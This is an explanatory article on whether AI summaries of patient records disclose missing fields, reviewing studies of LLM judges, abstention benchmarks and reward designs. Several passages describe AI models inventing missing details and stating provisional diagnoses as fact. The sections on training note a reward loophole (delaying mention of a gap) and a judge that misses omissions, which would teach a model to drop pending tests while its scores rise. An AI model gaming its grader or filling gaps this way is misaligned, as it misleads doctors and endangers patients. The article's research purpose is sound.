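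The doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study rated clinicians' summaries slightly higher overall than GPT-4's, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00. They thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information but much more likely to include unnecessary detail. In their comments, they identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The doctors correctly guessed whether GPT-4 or a clinician had written a summary about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

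*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The physicians' summaries were slightly more complete, the AI's were slightly more concise, and correctness did not differ significantly. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

Physicians also invent details in their notes, at least by some reviewers' standards. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a scribe company reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

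None of these comparisons measured whether clinicians disclose gaps more often than models do, and Du and colleagues had no clinician-written summaries to show whether clinicians also state uncertain diagnoses too firmly. If the allergies field is blank, a doctor who treated the patient may remember why or can ask, which a model that receives only the chart cannot do.

### Evidence of harm

In a study by Williams and colleagues, an emergency physician rated the potential harm of every error in GPT-4's summaries on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was only 0.57, with omissions averaging 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. In the most serious error, GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage by writing that the patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The actual diagnosis was migraine, and the physician scored the error 6, for potentially severe permanent harm. Omissions of an emergency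 stroke alert and of a measurement of pressure inside the eye each scored 4.

Those scores describe what could have happened. Known cases from ordinary care mostly concern false entries in records. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found an invented history of drug use in a medical letter. The closest thing to a safety notice came in August 2026 from Healthwatch England, which represents patients and found that scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

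Documented injuries from gaps that a summary didn't disclose are harder to find, partly because such gaps leave little evidence. If a patient reacted to penicillin, the hospital would record the reaction and the prescription. But to trace the mistake to a summary, an investigator would also need the summary the doctor read and the patient's record as it stood then.

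## How to test whether a summary states its gaps

It is hard to trace an injury to a sentence that nobody wrote, so it would be better to catch undisclosed gaps before a doctor reads the summary. The usual automatic test, a *faithfulness check*, breaks a summary into claims, looks for each one in the source and reports the share with support. Here is a third summary of the invented heart patient's record:

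> A 67-year-old presents with breathlessness. The patient has a blood pressure of 150/92 and takes bisoprolol.

The record supports all four of the summary's claims, so the summary gets a perfect score. It mentions none of the three gaps, but that doesn't lower the score because the test checks only the claims the summary makes. Deleting some of those claims wouldn't change the score either.

Some checks are designed to ignore missing information. Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, uses an LLM judge to compare clinical notes with transcripts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* prints the judge's prompt, which includes the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors."

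### Planting one error in each note

That paper, from August 2026, is also the most detailed test of whether LLM judges can find missing information. Its authors did the work at Composo, in the same project as the audit of three commercial scribes. They declare their commercial interest, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released the note pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers.

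The study is about omissions, but an undisclosed gap poses the same difficulty for a judge.

Researchers often score a generated note against a clinician's reference note. The Composo team first compared 98 such reference notes, from the public collections PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or treated the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

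In PriMock57, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones. About a tenth were lost expressions of uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure comes from a strict rubric and a single model as auditor, and PriMock57's notes are intentionally brief. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone using these notes as an answer key, because a generated note would match the reference if it omitted the same fact and would get no credit for including it.

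The team therefore built its own answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. For 27 consultations, people had already written their own lists, and the model found 646 of their 650 facts.
2. Models corrected the reference notes against these lists to produce clean notes. Of the 98 notes from the public collections, 17 still failed the strictest final check.
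3. Models made flawed copies of the clean notes, each with one error. They either removed a fact or added or altered one.
4. Models from two different families checked the newly built omissions. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main results use 495 of these pairs, 293 of them with an omission, plus 112 clean notes.

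### Judges find what is there

The study's first measure is *paired discrimination*, which compares a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(both score the same).

A judge that guesses which of two notes is flawed scores 0.5. A hospital never has the clean copy to compare against, so the study also showed the judge one note at a time and measured how often it flagged flawed notes and how often it flagged clean ones.

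The researchers tested eight versions of a judge. Every version checked whether the note's content had support, and some also checked whether anything important was missing. The versions also differed in whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and in whether they answered once or eight times with the results combined. The table shows four of the eight versions.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
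|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight versions, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The 40.3% in the second row is weaker than it looks because the same judge also flagged almost a third of the clean notes.

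All eight versions used one GPT model with reasoning turned off, which the researchers chose to reflect the budgets of real evaluations. They also ran two of the versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the imbalance remained. But the better of its two versions flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones, so the exact rates depend heavily on the model.

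The same imbalance appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that models reviewing answer keys detected planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. According to the paper, this is because a reviewer can challenge a wrong answer on the page but can find a missing one only by producing it.

People may catch omissions and other errors more evenly. The Composo paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. That experiment used a different task and different texts, and the Composo team ran no human comparison. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify because they have to recognize what is absent. Both could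 be true, since the physicians in the experiment missed most errors of either kind, so a human reviewer is not a dependable safeguard against omissions.

### Remedies that changed little

The Composo team tried five ways to improve the judges. The table shows how much each changed paired discrimination for omissions.

| Change | Effect on paired discrimination | Effect on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as support | +0.036 to +0.082 | More flawed notes flagged, but also more clean ones |
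| Give a score instead of yes or no | +0.043 to +0.073 | Fewer of both flagged |
| Answer eight times instead of once | +0.009 to +0.052 | Little change |
| Tell Composo's own judge to report omissions | +0.038 | Flawed notes flagged rise from 16.4% to 25.6%; clean ones stay at 12.1% |
| Have software rewrite the prompt | −0.023 and +0.004 in two trials | No usable gain |

Deleting "Omissions are NOT errors" from Composo's prompt didn't help. The improvement in the fourth row came from adding an instruction to flag clinically significant omissions.

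The software in the last row runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps versions that score better. In one trial, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar pattern when they compared LLM judges' and clinicians' assessments of whether chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions were complete. The judges' AUROC, the probability that a complete answer scores higher than an incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

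The researchers gave one of the judges, based on Llama 3.3, a new prompt that added examples and an instruction to search for missing information. The share of incomplete answers it flagged rose from 27% to 68% on one dataset, but its AUROC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The new prompt made the judge more likely to call an answer incomplete, but no better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones.

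A test that records only a verdict of "incomplete" would count a judge as successful even if it disagreed with the clinician about what was missing. When both rated an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

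### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones helped. The Composo team tested two methods that do this.

The first is a *pipeline*, a series of separate model calls. One call lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note. A second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A third checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

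The second is a single prompt that the rewriting software produced in an earlier trial. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each, and give a score out of 10. It did poorly until the researchers gave the model room to reason. They ran it three times per note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
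| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Information in the flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both are a clear improvement, but they still miss most of the omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place in the note but fully restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions still matter because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where someone looking up one section could miss it.

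Giving the judge a list of facts helped less than also asking it about each fact separately. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge's paired discrimination for omissions was 0.57. It rose to 0.63 when the researchers put the list in the prompt but still asked for one overall score, and to 0.79 when they asked for a separate present-or-absent answer for each fact.

An average also hides omissions. If one fact in 38 is missing, the share of facts in the note falls by less than three percentage points, which is within the normal variation between notes. On the subset, averaging the pipeline's answers caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Both methods flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

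A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which judge had given which answer, but is one of the paper's authors.

The pipeline is also worse than the ordinary judges at catching added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.66. Checking a summary against a list of facts won't reveal an invented one, because all the real facts can still be there. A hospital would also need a faithfulness check.

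Neither method's error rates carried over to real notes. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the audited scribes, using the same thresholds, but ran the single prompt once instead of three times.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a verified omission flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Notes with no verified error flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. Even so, a threshold from an artificial test needs checking on real notes before anyone relies on it.

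### A database record comes with its own list

Most of this difficulty comes from having to work out what a note should contain. A transcript has no fixed list of facts, so a model has to write one, and people can disagree about it. A database record comes with a *schema*, which defines its fields and so already lists what to check. A program can find every null without a language model.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* offers some support for using code to list the missing fields. Models were poor at listing all the words that satisfied a simple rule, but nearly perfect at writing the rule as code, which a computer could then apply. "Every field whose value is null" is also a simple rule that can be written as code.

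None of the notes in the Composo study included structured fields from a health record, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work on such a record.

The three states that Ferguson and colleagues use in ExtractBench (a value, an explicit null, or no field at all) also suit prose, because a summary can include a value, state that it is missing, or leave the field out. Combining these with the record gives the following outcomes:

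| In the record | Value in the summary | Gap stated in the summary | Field left out of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Correct or incorrect | False report of a gap | Omission |
| Null | Filled gap or unsupported "no" | Disclosed gap | Undisclosed gap |

The two outcomes in the last column look the same in the summary, so the tester needs the record to tell them apart.

A second benchmark with the same name, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, treats a field missing from the output as null. A model therefore gets full credit for a blank field whether it reports the blank or leaves the field out. That is reasonable when another program will read the output, because the program can treat both as empty. If a summary test used the same rule, a summary that didn't mention a gap would score as well as one that did.

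Ferguson and colleagues also attach a scoring rule to each field in the schema. For example, an identification number must match exactly, while a name can differ in wording. The same approach would suit a summary, where "short of breath" is an acceptable version of "breathlessness" but a blood pressure of 150/92 should appear exactly.

The scoring rules also need to cover ambiguous statements about gaps. "No allergies recorded" could mean that the field is blank or that someone recorded the absence of allergies. It is safer to score it as an unsupported claim that the patient has no allergies, since a hurried doctor could read it that way.

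### Blanking one field at a time

The following illustrative test is based on these studies but is not an established benchmark. The tester introduces one gap at a time, as the Composo team did with one error, and asks a specific question about each field.

1. Choose records in which every field has a confirmed value, and decide which fields a reader would need to know were blank.
2. For each of those fields, make a copy of the record with that field set to null and everything else unchanged. Keep the complete record for comparison.
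3. Generate a summary of every copy with the same system and instructions.
4. For the blanked field, decide whether the summary contains a disclosed gap, an undisclosed gap, a filled gap or an unsupported "no".
5. For every field that still has a value, check whether the summary reports it as missing. If it does, count a false report of a gap.

Suppose the blanked field is the heart patient's medicine, which was bisoprolol.

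| In the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| "The record has no entry for medicines." | Disclosed gap |
| Nothing about medicines | Undisclosed gap |
| "The patient takes ramipril." | Filled gap |
| "The patient takes no medicines." | Unsupported "no" |
| "The record has no blood pressure reading." | False report of a gap, since 150/92 is on file |

If the summary still mentions bisoprolol, the tester should search the rest of the record before counting this as a gap the model filled. The drug may also be in a free-text note, in which case the model reported it correctly and the blanking failed. This could happen often, since 32% of the facts examined in the Composo study's clean notes were in more than one place.

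The results should include at least three rates:

- disclosure rate = disclosed gaps / blanked fields
- invention rate = (filled gaps + unsupported "no" answers) / blanked fields
- false-report rate = false reports of a gap / fields that still have a value

If all nine fields matter, one complete nine-field record yields nine copies, each with a different field blanked. Fifty records would give 450 blanked fields and 3,600 fields with values. If the system disclosed 360 of the 450 gaps, its disclosure rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the 450 results were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because nine copies of one record have a lot in common. The Composo team handled the same problem by treating each consultation as a single unit in its statistics.

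The three rates should stay separate, as CROWN-QA's two error rates do, because a single total could hide that a system that discloses many gaps also reports real values as missing. A vague sentence such as "some information was unavailable" should count as an undisclosed gap, because it doesn't say which field is missing. This is stricter than TrustDABench, which gives half credit for a partial refusal.

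An LLM judge could answer the questions in steps 4 and 5 one field at a time, with people checking a sample of its answers. The Composo results suggest that such narrow questions work better than asking whether the summary discloses its gaps. However, the judges in that study looked for medical facts, not for statements that a fact was missing.

### Scoring the heart patient's record by hand

The invented record already has three gaps, so we don't need to blank any of its fields. The table shows scores for the four-claim summary from the start of this section, the fluent one with "no known allergies", and the 46-word one that states all three gaps.

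| Field | Four-claim summary | Fluent summary | 46-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies (blank) | Undisclosed gap | Unsupported "no" | Disclosed gap |
| Smoking (not asked) | Undisclosed gap | Filled gap | Disclosed gap |
| Kidney function test (pending) | Undisclosed gap | Undisclosed gap | Disclosed gap |
| Heart failure (provisional) | Omission | Stated as fact | Stated as provisional |
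| Previous surgery (none) | Omission | Omission | Correct |
| Age, complaint, blood pressure, medicine | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Gaps disclosed** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Gaps filled or reported as "no"** | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **False reports of a gap** | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **Claims with support in the record** | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 9 of 9 |

The first and third summaries both get a perfect score on a faithfulness check, but their disclosure rates are completely different. The first and second both have a disclosure rate of zero, but the second also has an invention rate of two thirds.

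Heart failure needs its own line because its field isn't blank. The tester could check how the summary handles such entries by changing a diagnosis from confirmed to provisional and seeing whether the summary changes too.

### Ways the test could mislead

A model could get a perfect disclosure rate by listing every blank. Readers want that list for a record with nine fields, but for a hospital record with hundreds of fields, most of them blank for good reasons, it would make everything else hard to find. The Composo pipeline had a similar problem when the researchers let it flag notes for less important missing facts as well as critical ones. It then caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes.

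Step 1 is therefore to identify which blanks matter, and the test should also count how many unimportant ones the summary mentions. The people or models doing the grading then have to agree on which blanks are important. When two models graded the same details in the Composo study without written guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders from different model families reached 0.66 when they used a written rubric with examples.

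The result also depends on where the tester makes the blank. Putting a null in the database tests the whole system, including any software that fills or drops blanks before the record reaches the model, while putting it in the model's input text tests only the model. A system could pass the model-only test and fail the whole-system test, so a hospital choosing a product should test with a null in the database.

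It is also unusual for an otherwise complete record to have one blank, because real blanks come in groups, as when a patient arrives unconscious and nobody can ask about allergies, smoking or medicines. A model might mention a single conspicuous gap but not a group of ten, or it might be more likely to mention gaps when there are ten. The test also covers only fields in the schema, so it would never reveal that nobody had asked the heart patient about alcohol.

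A hospital could address some of these problems by scoring a sample of its own incomplete records by hand, using the same categories. Staff would know where the gaps are because they can see which fields are null, but they would need to find out why each field is null before judging whether the summary gave the right reason.

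## Training models to say what a record does not contain

A test like this measures how often a model discloses gaps, and developers can use similar scores to train it to disclose more of them. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring gives no credit for "the record has no entry", the model learns to supply a value instead.

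### Why guessing pays on most tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

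*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

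The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer.

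Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule so the model can adjust to it. They tested this with a simple safeguard against wrong answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Plain accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers cost 1 point, rule stated |
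|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule didn't make the models estimate their chances of being right accurately. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

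### Scoring a summary field by field

A summary of the invented heart patient's record involves nine choices, whereas a quiz answer involves one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their theory can cover longer texts by counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error. If each of nine statements is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or 63%. With a threshold of 75%, the model should then write nothing, even though each statement is well above it. Scoring each field separately avoids this problem.

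The grader also has to compare the summary with the record, not with the truth about the patient. Suppose 90% of patients whose allergy field is blank have no allergies. If answers were graded against the truth, a model that wrote "no known allergies" for all of these patients would earn an average of 0.6 points per answer at the 75% threshold. It would be rewarded for unsupported "no" answers. A grader that used the record would mark all of these answers wrong, including the ones that happened to be true.

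A summary can also leave a field out without anyone noticing, whereas everyone can see when a quiz question has no answer. Kalai and colleagues include omitting details among the ways a model can signal uncertainty. That is reasonable in a biography, but in a patient summary it leaves a gap that the reader isn't told about. A scoring rule for summaries therefore has to give more points for stating that a value is missing than for not mentioning it. When a record has no entry for allergies, saying so is correct and deserves the same credit as reporting a correct value.

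The following rule meets these conditions. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested its weights.

| Field in the record | Summary gives a value | Summary states a gap | Summary leaves the field out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a value | +1 if it matches, −3 if not | −3 | 0 |
| Blank, and the reader needs to know | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Blank, and the reader doesn't need to know | −3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under this rule, the fluent summary of the heart patient's record scores −5 because it has four correct values and three errors: the allergies, the smoking history and the heart failure stated without qualification. The four-claim summary scores 4 and the 46-word one scores 9.

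### Reasoning training made abstention worse in 2025

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They also made unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

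The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share was close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed their average score.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing context, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

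In Tülu 3, an open model with a saved copy from each stage of training, the problem seems to start with training on example answers. Abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during that stage, although that stage and the next, training on pairs of better and worse answers, improved abstention for most types of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example answers included too few questions with missing context, and that rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, but they didn't retrain a model to test either explanation.

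The scores are out of date because the models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025. The LLM judge was also small and matched human labels only 88% of the time. Reasoning does not always hurt, since it greatly reduced errors in Min and colleagues' test when the text stated what a source covered. Where it does hurt, the cause may be what the training rewarded, in which case different rewards should help.

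### Training models to act on what they detect

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* distinguishes noticing that a question lacks information from abstaining as a result. Its method, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to begin its reasoning by deciding whether the question is answerable. If the model decides it isn't, it must stop and abstain.

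The researchers first trained two models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete questions and questions with a missing premise, most of them mathematical. One part of the reward, the task reward, was as follows:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers incorrectly | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | +1 | 0 | −1 |
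| Missing premise | No correct answer exists | 0 | +1 |

This reward sets a threshold too. Let u be the model's estimate of the chance that something is missing, and c its chance of answering a complete question correctly. Abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns (1 − u)c, so abstaining is better when

u > (1 + c)/(2 + c).

If c is 90%, the model should abstain only when it is at least 66% sure that information is missing.

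Other rewards encouraged the model to follow the format and to act on its own judgment. A much smaller reward, at most 0.1 points either way, favoured shorter responses when the model failed to abstain and longer ones when it didn't solve a complete question. The table compares the method with the original models, with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information, and with reinforcement learning that used only the task reward. The first two columns of results show percentages for questions with missing information, and the third shows percentages for complete ones.

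| Model | Method | Detected the problem | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| | Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| | Task reward only | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| | Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| | Task reward only | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
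| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

When the models detected the problem, they abstained only about 40% of the time before training and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Detection improved less consistently. Qwen was no better at detecting the problem after Judge-Then-Solve than with a prompt, and it still missed about 27% of cases. The tests included MediQ and other subjects besides maths, so the improvement wasn't limited to the kind of question most common in training. But the researchers trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

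A model could write a summary in the same order, first listing the gaps that matter and then writing the text. Older text-generation systems had a separate step for choosing content, and this would restore it.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reward a model for stopping soon after it notices that something is missing. They found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and that the rest might be redundant. Their reward, called SURE, is

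r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains correctly. If it reasons for 40 sentences, it gets about 0.63, and if it stops after 12, it gets 0.92. A model could also raise its score by waiting until sentence 38 to mention the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but found that the models shortened their reasoning instead.

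The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Some of the training questions came from QuestBench, which removes one variable from a school maths problem. On average, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and reasoning became 44% shorter. A simple length penalty reduced accuracy by 9 points.

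A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, with a loss of only 2 points, so efficiency can't explain the whole gain. Practice on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions probably explains part of it. Every prompt also included a warning that information might be missing, which a summarizing tool's prompts may lack.

Another approach needs no training. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) have a model reconstruct the question from its reasoning alone, then abstain if the reconstructed question differs too much from the original. For example, if the model had assumed that the dog weighs 20 kg, the reconstructed question would probably include a weight that the owner never gave. The method made the best decisions about when to abstain in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. With gpt-oss-120b, it was right 76.2% of the time on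 average, compared with 64.8% for the best alternative.

### Training data made from records

All these studies used questions. To train a model to summarize records, a developer could take one complete record and make several copies that differ in a single field. The table shows five versions of the heart patient's allergies field.

| Entry in the record | Correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Penicillin | The patient is allergic to penicillin. |
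| Blank | The record has no entry for allergies. |
| Pending, letter from family doctor | The hospital is waiting for allergy information from the family doctor. |
| No known allergies | The patient has no known allergies. |
| Penicillin, unconfirmed | The record lists a penicillin allergy that nobody has confirmed. |

The copies differ only in the allergies field, so only that field can explain the difference in wording. The copies can also be used to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the field is blank, "no entry for allergies" is a better answer than "no known allergies", and when the field records a negative, the order is reversed. A model that always chose the same sentence would be wrong half the time, as in Min and colleagues' matched pairs.

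Some copies should teach the model when not to mention a blank, such as when the date of the last operation is empty because the patient has never had one. The developer should also keep some fields out of training and use them to test whether the model has learned to report blanks in general or only a set phrase about allergies.

In theory, a model should be able to learn to report missing data, because "if the field is null, say so" is a simple pattern. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on them, even if its training text is free of errors and includes many examples of "I don't know". The null rule works only if the null reaches the model, so the training records should go through the same software as the real ones.

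Researchers have tried parts of this plan. QuestBench and the missing-premise questions remove one necessary fact and keep the original for comparison, and training on such questions made models better at abstaining. *Auto-Fill* (2026) hides values in tables for the opposite purpose, to train a model to supply them from its own knowledge and the rest of the column. The input could look identical in both kinds of training, so the instruction would have to specify whether the user wants an estimate or a report of what is on file.

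Developers also have a reason to reward estimates. *Data Language Models* (2026) scores models by how close their estimates come to values removed from tables. The general-purpose language models were more accurate than older statistical methods, with average errors of 0.235 to 0.296 compared with 0.302 to 0.424. A model that wrote "not recorded" instead of an estimate would fail this test.

Training a model only on complete documents may teach it to invent details that are missing. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites a report on models trained to extract data from randomized trials. When these models received papers about other kinds of study, they invented details that a trial would normally have. A model trained only on full patient records might fill in blanks for the same reason.

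Training on the complete set of record versions, with summaries as the output, remains a proposal. Training on questions may not transfer to writing summaries, because a question names what is missing and a request for a summary does not.

### What the training could get wrong

A model can learn to report gaps that don't exist. After Judge-Then-Solve training, the DeepSeek model declined to answer 7.6% of complete questions and Qwen declined 5.3%, although the original models had answered them all. When blanks are rare, even a low rate of false reports can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a field is blank in 20 of 1,000 records, and a model reports 90% of the blanks but also reports 5% of the recorded values as missing. It will correctly report 18 gaps and falsely report 49. Nearly three quarters of its "not recorded" statements will be wrong, and doctors are likely to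 start ignoring them.

The mix of training examples may contribute to this. About 60% of the questions in Tsvilodub and colleagues' training set were unanswerable, while most of the important fields in a hospital record are probably blank much less often. A developer could include many blanks in training to give the model practice, then measure how often it makes false reports on records with a realistic number of blanks.

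Training might also produce routine caveats. If every summary ends with "some information may be unavailable", the sentence doesn't help readers distinguish a complete record from one with a blank allergies field. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats as a form of abstention, so a reward based on their definition might encourage routine caveats. A better grader would deduct points when the same sentence appears in the summary of a complete record.

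The grader is a larger risk, because LLM judges often overlook what is missing. If a judge gave full marks to a summary that left out the kidney test, and slightly favored shorter text, reinforcement learning would teach the model to leave out pending tests. Developers might not notice, because the scores would rise.

A safer design would borrow from Gourabathina and colleagues' method. A second model would read only the summary and try to reconstruct the record, marking each field as a value, a stated gap or "not mentioned". Ordinary code would then compare the reconstruction with the real record. A "no" for allergies would be an error if the real field were null, and "not mentioned" for the kidney test would reveal the undisclosed gap. The second model could still misread a sentence, but it wouldn't have to infer what the summary ought to contain. None of these studies tested this design.

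### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of errors. It also includes giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, which would seem to cover the fact that a kidney result is missing.

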